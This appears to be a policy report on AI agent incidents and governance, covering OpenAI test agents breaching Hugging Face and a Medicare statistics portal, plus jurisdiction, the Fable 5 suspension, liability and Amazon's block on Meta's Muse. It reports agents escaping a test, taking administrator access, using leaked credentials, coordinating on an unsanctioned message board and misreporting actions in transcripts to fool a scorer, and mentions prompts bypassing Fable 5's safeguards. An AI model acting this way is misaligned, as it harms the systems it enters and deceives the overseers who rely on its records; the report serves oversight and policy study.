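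The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left in an account with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had described an attacker it could not identify.

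Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't switch them off. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it did so in stages. It blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down every job using a model from the research model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version, which staff had found after the earlier sweep.

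After OpenAI learned whose agents these were, it took nine days to stop the last version it found. If the hospitals' agreement let one of them demand that an agent stop, the agent's vendor would have to know everywhere the agent was running.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before 11 July. The agents had been using their unsanctioned message board since May.

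| When | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who ran the July response did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and to the message board | The on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
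| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The responders who investigated on 27 June knew about both the test and the message board two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

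This happened within one company, OpenAI, and even there different teams had different parts of the information. The problem would be worse across companies, because OpenAI staff could at least look up one another's incident reports.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The other intrusion took much longer to come to light. In June an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medical care in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal that a government agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in San Francisco), the agent got in and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the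 Australian government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

Services Australia did not notice. Neither did OpenAI, until it went back over billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had the incident on record by 12 August, but it did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili*. From then on, the government's response went as follows:

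- **11 September.** Staff find the email during their daily sweep, about 35 hours after it arrived.
- **14 September.** After the weekend, they begin checking whether the flaw is real.
- **15 September.** Testers confirm it. The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government, and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- **16 September.** The Directorate contacts OpenAI's Australian team.
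- **19 September.** The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident.

OpenAI had a quicker way to reach the government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had already had the incident on record for about three weeks when they met.

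OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The agency, which had no reason to look until the email arrived, then searched its own logs to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI described. Reports still differ on how far the agent got. HeadTopics reports that it reached three government websites, while TRT Haber reports that it reached Services Australia's data and three other systems.

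### Where the time went

The days in this table run from the agents' first access to the outside organisation's system.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the agents | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who ran them | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| First access | 11 July | 19 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by day 5 | OpenAI, by day 54 |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | Day 9 | By day 54 |
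| OpenAI tells the system's owner | Day 9 | Day 83 |
| The owner closes the way in | By day 5 | Day 88 |
| Who could switch the agents off | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The 88-day Medicare delay had three parts. For up to 54 days, nobody knew. For the next 29, OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia. The agency then took five days to read the email, confirm the flaw and act.

If a law had required OpenAI to report the incident within three days of recording it, the portal would have gone offline on about day 62 instead of day 88, 30% sooner. Most of the delay would have remained, because such a deadline doesn't shorten the time before the developer finds out. OpenAI may have found the incident somewhat earlier than 12 August, the latest date the documents allow, in which case the deadline would have saved more time.

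Even the agency's share of the delay was long by current standards. HeadTopics reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Services Australia took about 135 hours from receiving the email to taking the portal offline. There is no sign that anyone else used the flaw in that time, but the agency could not have counted on that.

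### Why the records did not join up

Attributing an action to an agent is a separate task from attributing it to the person or organisation responsible for that agent. From more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face established that a system of automated agents had carried out the attack, but it could not name the company behind them. Its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, but a server name identifies a company only to someone who recognises it.

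The agents took some actions using credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and had been exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 such credentials in a single public dataset. A check that only tests whether a credential is valid would have accepted them and recorded an innocent user as responsible.

The IETF draft on agent authentication recommends short-lived credentials, which would have reduced this problem because a credential that lasts a few minutes has usually expired by the time someone finds it online. Registering agents would have helped less, because a register identifies only agents whose operators enrol them, and nobody would enrol an agent that is supposed to stay inside a test. If such an agent gets out and uses a person's login, the receiving system has to recognise it by its behaviour.

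OpenAI, by contrast, held the transcripts of individual agents but had not connected them with the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed. The transcripts also show how hard it can be to tell which agent was responsible for an action, since the agent that performed it might have been carrying out another agent's request. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they sampled had at some point received work that led back to it.

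This made little difference to who was responsible, because OpenAI ran all the agents. It could matter a great deal among the hospitals. If the German agent placed an order at the Singapore agent's request, each hospital could blame the other, and the record of the order would not be enough to decide which should pay.

The agents also altered some of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined misreported some of what an agent had done, always on a small scale. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to mislead the test's automated scorer, not people. An altered transcript would still mislead anyone who relied on it, and signing it would not correct it. The hospitals should therefore record actions where the agents cannot reach the record, for example in the supplier's order system.

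Other companies held some of the evidence. The storage account belonged to a customer of a firm that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had also taken over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The activity would probably have looked to either firm like a customer using its own account, and neither would have had a reason to contact Hugging Face or OpenAI.

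Hugging Face also tried to analyze its own logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. A hospital that plans to investigate leaks with a commercial model should find out in advance whether the model will process the evidence.

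### How far to trust the two accounts

Much of what is public about Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, so the work of Wijk and colleagues is valuable. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

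They concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier trouble during training, so the explanation of why staff did not act on the warnings rests on OpenAI's word. It is fairly credible because the company is admitting its own mistakes, but OpenAI could still have left out others.

Outsiders who work from a developer's records can still disagree with it about why its agents acted as they did. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face could not have learned either motive from its own logs, which recorded the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

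The Australian government has released less. Officials from several agencies carried out a review that produced 18 recommendations, but the government has not published the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The emails from Services Australia document the government's side in detail but do not explain why OpenAI waited 29 days.

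The two cases are also not a fair sample of what goes wrong. They are public because Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and OpenAI reread its old logs. Without that review, the Medicare access might still be unknown. Incidents with more activity are also easier to find. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, while a single agent entered the Medicare portal early on a Friday morning.

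Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These reports aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or how many runs went well.

Both intrusions also involved internal agents without the usual protections. OpenAI reports that when it repeated the ExploitGym test with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Agents in ordinary commercial use may therefore break out far less often. When they do, tracing them could take longer than in these two cases, because the records would be split between the developer, the deployer and the hosting company, whereas OpenAI filled all three roles for most of the activity here.

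### What has changed since July

OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning used to focus on internal coding, and now also covers training and testing. It is building software that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task, which would address the slow shutdown in July. New rules will define who decides on a pause, who coordinates notice to outsiders, and which signals staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents.

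OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had tuned the monitor with this incident in mind, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June the responders had traced an alert to the right test, but the test continued. The more important change may be that staff must now pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

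OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for publishing incidents. In September an Australian ministerial adviser, citing news reports, wrote that these were six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Counting 12 business days from 12 August, the Medicare incident would have become public by 28 August, 13 days before Services Australia received the email. But publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it invites others to exploit it, so there needs to be a separate, earlier deadline for telling the owner.

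Services Australia had its own reasons for keeping quiet. Its head of cyber security texted the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Secrecy is understandable while a flaw is open, but the developer and the victim may both prefer silence, which leaves other organisations with similar systems unaware of the problem.

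In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the review and said the government would set up an AI safety regulator.

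The published recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although news reports made the duty sound more settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. HeadTopics reports that companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties, and that the government has not set the reporting period. National standards due by the end of the year would set out how to notify the government of incidents.

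METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigations. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November, when it agreed to host outside assessors.

### Evidence for the four views

Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and only OpenAI found the Medicare access, which supports the case for having each developer secure its own system. No outside body can replace that work. But OpenAI had three warnings before Hugging Face and let the tests go on, and Services Australia learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI chose to tell it. The hospitals could accept that a vendor is best placed to find faults in its agent and still refuse to let the vendor decide when to report them.

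A central body might have shortened the delay at Hugging Face. If the company had sent it the server name on 16 July, and the body had kept a directory of who runs which servers, it could have identified OpenAI that day. It could not have found the Medicare access before August, because neither side had anything to report. The Australian response also shows that a report to one office may not reach the rest of the government. Services Australia had not contacted the country's AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when a ministerial adviser asked whether it had. Any overseer would need a single address for urgent reports, monitored at weekends as well.

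Checks on each interaction can miss attacks. OpenAI had placed controls between its test environment and the internet, and the agents got past them. At Hugging Face, a combination of signals revealed the attack, not any single action. But public incidents are poor evidence of how many actions such checks refuse, because attacks that a check stops rarely make the news. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls. For limit B, the hospitals could refuse messages that contain patient data and also have someone look for patterns in the messages that got through.

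The events of 20 July give the fourth view its best support. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, they connected their investigations in less than a day. They had already been in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking about its own data, and they did not find the link. Companies therefore need to agree beforehand on what to compare.

Two companies can compare stolen credentials without showing them to each other. Each hashes the credentials it has found, using the same method, and they exchange only the hashes. Identical hashes mean that both have found the same credential. The hospitals could exchange hashes of compromised logins this way, along with the agent identifiers and server names involved.

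None of this would have helped Services Australia. It had no agreement with OpenAI and no reason to expect an OpenAI agent in its statistics portal. The two met in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment. The hospitals' supplier could be in the same position if a stranger's agent used a hospital's login to order gloves. The supplier would have to notice something odd about the order, such as the time or delivery address, and phone the hospital before shipping.

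## Whose law applies, and how far does it reach?

International lawyers treat making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers, because a country can pass a law about almost anything but can enforce it only where it has some hold over the people or companies involved. Australia can make it an offence to break into a Medicare portal from San Francisco, but it can't send police there to investigate. To enforce a rule against a foreign company, a state usually needs the company to have or want something inside the country, such as an office, a bank account or customers.

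### Four claims on one order

Suppose the Australian and Singapore hospitals have already committed $60,000 when the German hospital's agent orders $35,000 of implants. The order takes the joint total to $95,000. It also includes a Singapore patient's surgery date, so it breaks both limits. The agent's developer is in California, and the agent runs on servers in Ireland. Each of these facts gives some state a reason to claim authority:

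| Basis of the claim | Country | What its authorities could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is | United States | Order the developer to change or withdraw the agent | They have no record of the order and little reason to care about it |
| Where the deployer is | Germany | Investigate and fine the hospital | They cannot question staff in Singapore about how the date got out |
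| Where the effect falls | Singapore, and Australia for the budget | Open a case on behalf of the patient or the hospital that lost money | The German hospital may have no property there to seize |
| Where the computing runs | Ireland | Order the hosting company to preserve records or shut the agent down | The vendor could move the agent to another country within minutes |

The claims over the patient's data overlap and can conflict. Singapore's privacy regulator might ask for the German agent's log, which also contains German patients' data, and EU law restricts sending that data abroad. A US court can order a US company to hand over records it stores in Ireland, but EU law generally doesn't recognise such an order unless a treaty supports it. The developer could then break one law by obeying the other.

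Limit A, by contrast, is a $90,000 budget that the three hospitals set for themselves. Overspending it is not an offence in any of these countries, so only a contract protects it. The hospitals therefore have to agree in advance which country's law governs the contract and which court or arbitrator hears disputes.

The data laws also leave a gap. If messages from two hospitals identify a patient only when combined, each regulator would look at its own hospital's message and might find nothing wrong with it.

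### What the EU can do

The EU's AI Act covers deployers in the EU and companies that put AI models or systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It also covers foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. The Californian developer and the German hospital clearly fall under it. The Singapore hospital arguably does too, because its agent's message fed into an order in Germany.

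Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, which can do many kinds of task. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Several regulators could be responsible for one agent. The Commission's AI Office oversees the models and any AI system built by the same company as its underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities oversee most other systems. If the German hospital bought its agent from the company that made the model, the AI Office would oversee both the model and the agent. If a software firm built the agent on a rented model, the AI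 Office would oversee the model and a German authority would oversee the agent.

The Commission's only known enforcement step so far is requesting information. It sent its first formal requests in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

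In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations, and whether any EU-based organisation was affected. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests and was assessing the replies.

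Such a case would test how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the Hugging Face intrusion took place during a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the Act doesn't apply during testing but starts to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official counted Hugging Face as an example. This reading bases the EU's claim on where the effect falls. It makes sense as policy, since a victim can be harmed whether or not the agent was on sale, but it fits poorly with a law written mainly about products on the market. Newsit mentions another route, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would avoid arguing over whether an escaped test model had entered the market, though the companies could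 still point to the Act's exemptions for research.

### American rules, binding and voluntary

California's frontier AI law has applied to the developers of the largest models since January 2026. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties. Only a few serious kinds of incident must be reported, so the Medicare access, which injured nobody, probably would not have qualified. Illinois and New York have also passed laws, but New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. No US system generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

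The White House Accord, which US technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary, so no regulator or court can enforce it. An executive order from June likewise invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. But the government can back a voluntary scheme with a threat. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). He was referring to the department's recent action against Anthropic.

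| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Does it cover interactions between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers with a link to the EU market | AI Office and national authorities | Partly, through a code for model providers |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | State attorney general | Only if an interaction leads to a reportable incident |
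| California's AB 316, on liability | Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system | Courts, when somebody sues | It removes one excuse but doesn't divide the blame |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Nobody | Not as an enforceable duty |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to addressing the hospitals' problem. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) calls it the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks that arise when agents interact. Its duties fall on each model's provider, though. The Californian developer might have to assess how its model behaves among other agents, but nobody would have to keep count of the three hospitals' orders.

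### The Fable 5 suspension

The strongest action any government has taken against a frontier model came from the developer's home country. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

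According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered it to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. US citizens could in principle have kept their access, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone.

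On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, after everyone else had gone without the models for 18 days.

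#### Was it an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It sends such letters fairly regularly about chips bound for China, but applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which let the department claim authority based on nationality as well as territory.

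Whether it could do so here depends on what the controlled technology is. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. Controlling them would affect only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, who may include researchers needed to fix the safeguards.
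- **Dangerous outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack could count as information needed to develop or use controlled equipment or software. The letter named the models, however, not any particular output.
- **Any use of the running model.** This matches what Anthropic was told to do, but export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough.

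The government's best argument for the third reading is that a foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak, because the rule on releases to foreigners doesn't cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

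The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, had not needed to approve the letter.

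#### One state's rule through one supplier

Enforcement through a single supplier needed no treaty. Within hours, one letter to one company changed what customers worldwide could do. By comparison, the Commission sent its first questions three weeks after gaining its powers.

The midnight shutdown was also crude. A supplier can apply a rule precisely only if it already holds the information the rule depends on. Anthropic could have cut off a named account that night, but it had not recorded every user's nationality, so it enforced a rule about foreigners by cutting off everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The shutdown suggests that a model on its developer's servers has one.

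Companies also have reason to do more than a rule requires, because the penalty is for doing too little. When the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the International Criminal Court, firms cancelled his hotel bookings and returned his parcels, and his health insurer tried to drop him, according to The Straits Times' *Life without US tech?*. He said that compliance departments preferred "not to take any form of risk".

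Agents make a rule about people even harder to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that passed requests to the models, including software that switches to the newest model automatically. Such a search might have shown the German hospital that its purchasing agent ran on Fable 5. Its vendor could have moved the agent to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but nobody had tested the agent on that model.

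Better identity systems would not have solved this easily. The signed grants in the third view record whom an agent acts for and what it may buy, but not anyone's nationality. The German hospital would have been simple to exclude, since US rules count a company incorporated abroad as foreign. But an American hospital with foreign staff would have had to record the nationality of each person whose request might reach the model. Biometric Update points out that who may collect such data, and how people can challenge a refusal, are political questions.

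The order also affected how the model behaved after it came back. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A programmer in Berlin has a stricter Fable 5 because of a negotiation in Washington. Customers abroad had no part in those talks, in which Anthropic also agreed to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

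A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The hospitals could follow Röttger's advice on a small scale by requiring notice of a suspension and a tested replacement, but a contract would not let Anthropic ignore an American order.

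### What Australia could do to OpenAI

In the Medicare case, the effect was in Australia, while the developer, the agent's operator and most of the evidence were in California. Australia had a clear reason to act but few means. Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A parliamentary committee cannot practically compel a witness who stays abroad.

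The hearing still produced useful evidence. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited to write to Services Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said that when Altman met the deputy prime minister in early September, others at the company knew about the intrusion but Altman did not. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites, and said it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

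It was less clear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. A ministerial briefing of 18 September identified no regulatory implications, according to documents described by Information Age. By the time of the hearing, the government was considering whether the access had been illegal. Computer intrusion laws commonly require that someone intended to gain access without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to do that. A country can therefore have authority over the effects of an agent's actions even if those actions don't fit any of its offences.

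After the hearing, the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to the prime minister recommending independent safety audits, with expert access to company systems, and clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. They also proposed requiring any company that trains frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models.

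That last condition could give Australia the influence it lacked. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main customers of large data centres that developers plan to build there, and the projects still need clearance. A government that can refuse a data centre has more influence over a foreign developer than one that can only invite it to a hearing. But that influence is limited, because Australia wants the investment and a company that dislikes the terms can train its models elsewhere.

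The government plans to legislate in 2027, but a duty to report would not bind a developer that has no business in Australia and no reason to obey.

### Who pays when several developers' agents combine

Regulators can punish a company, but a patient whose data leaked would usually have to sue for compensation. Suppose the German purchasing agent, built by company X, sends an order to company Y's ordering agent. That agent picks company Z's translation agent from a public directory to put the order into the supplier's language. The translation includes a surgery date that should have stayed inside the hospital. No person chose company Z's agent, and the hospital may not know that it took part.

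California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a Californian court, none of the three companies could blame the software for acting on its own. Each could still blame the other two. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that both AB 316 and the EU's division between providers and deployers assume one system with an identifiable developer. She works through three older legal doctrines and finds that each runs into trouble:

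- Product liability distinguishes the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product. Here a program chose the part while it was running, so a court would have to decide whether company Y had assembled anything.
- An employer answers for what an employee does on the job. The same idea could apply to agents, but it needs somebody who authorised the act, and nobody authorised the choice of company Z's agent.
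- Several wrongdoers can share liability for one harm. The patient would have to prove what each contributed, and agents often leave no record of what they passed to one another.

Srinivasan proposes three remedies. The law should require a log at every hand-over between agents, with the instructions, the output and the developer's name. Each agent should have a verifiable identity that leads back to its developer. Legislators should also say how companies share the cost, and she offers three options. If the patient's loss is $60,000, a court finds X 50% responsible, Y 30% and Z 20%, and company Z is bankrupt, they would work out as follows:

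| Option | What the patient collects if logs establish the shares | What happens without logs |
|---|---|---|
| Each company is liable for the whole | $60,000 from X or Y, which then bears Z's $12,000 | She can still collect everything if she proves that X or Y contributed |
| Each company pays its own share | $48,000 | The court has no basis for setting the shares |
| The law presumes that the coordinating agent's developer is responsible | Up to $60,000 from Y, or less if Y uses the logs to shift the blame | $60,000 from Y |

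The options differ mainly in who loses when evidence is missing. Under the presumption, company Y has a reason to keep good logs, because those logs are its only defence. Y is also the company that could have limited which agents its software may hire. But cautious developers might let their agents work only with a few approved partners, which would shut out small firms like Z.

Full logs would also spread the patient data further. The hospitals could store hashes of the messages instead and let each company keep the originals, though a company that deleted its originals would leave the investigator with very little.

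Srinivasan is arguing about doctrine, not reporting court decisions, so nobody yet knows how judges will handle such a case. AB 316 would also be of little use to the patient if she sued in Germany. The hospitals' agreement could divide the cost among its members, but it could not limit the rights of a patient who never signed it.

### Ships as a comparison

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest learning from shipping, which has long dealt with foreign vessels. They want agents to have something comparable to the signals ships broadcast, which let others track a ship's location and speed and look up its owner. The system for agents would include unique identifiers, registries and central incident reports. They also point to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets out states' duties to cooperate with each other.

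Maritime law also divides authority in a way that resembles the four claims on the hospital's order. Each ship sails under the flag of one country, which is responsible for making it meet safety rules. Some owners register in countries that check very little, so ports inspect foreign ships when they arrive and detain unsafe ones whatever their flag. Neighbouring countries share the results so that inspectors can concentrate on the worst ships.

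The Fable 5 order resembled action by a flag state, since the United States used its authority over a company at home. The EU's power to restrict market access is more like a port's. Port inspection is the more useful model for the hospitals because it doesn't depend on the developer's country to regulate the developer. Their supplier could ask every agent that tries to order for its credentials and test results, and refuse any that don't meet its standards.

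The comparison with ships has several weaknesses. An agent may use a model from one country, software from another and servers in a third, so it has no obvious flag. Inspectors have days to prepare while a ship travels to port, but an agent arrives in under a second. Port inspectors also work from detailed international safety conventions that most shipping nations have accepted, and no equivalent exists for agents.

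The two differ most on detention. An unsafe ship detained in port cannot sail to the next one. If the hospitals' supplier refuses an agent, the agent can contact another supplier a moment later, and that supplier will have no warning unless the suppliers share their lists.

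## What happens when some developers and states stay outside?

Suppliers that share their lists can still warn one another only about agents they recognise. Some agents never identify themselves as agents. Some run on models that anyone can download, so no developer can switch them off. Others come from countries whose governments have declined the common rules. The four views differ greatly on how to handle these agents.

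### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that handles email, calendars and shopping, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* explains that Muse reaches partner retailers through connectors, which are agreed software links to their systems, and visits every other shop through an ordinary browser on a cloud computer.

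Amazon, which was not a partner, began blocking Muse on 20 September. Shoppers who sent the agent to Amazon's site saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the site's terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

The terms predate Muse. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) set four requirements for agents:

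- Every web request includes the text "Agent/" followed by the agent's name.
- The agent doesn't imitate human typing or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep software out.
- It answers truthfully when a site tries to find out whether it is a person.
- It doesn't evade blocks, and it stays away if Amazon asks.

Such rules are rare. ConductAtlas' August 2026 record, *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, classifies the clause as unique among the 352 platforms whose terms ConductAtlas tracks.

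Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which has to accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta answers that passwords go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without the model seeing them. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) adds that users approve every purchase and that a separate security agent checks what Muse sends out.

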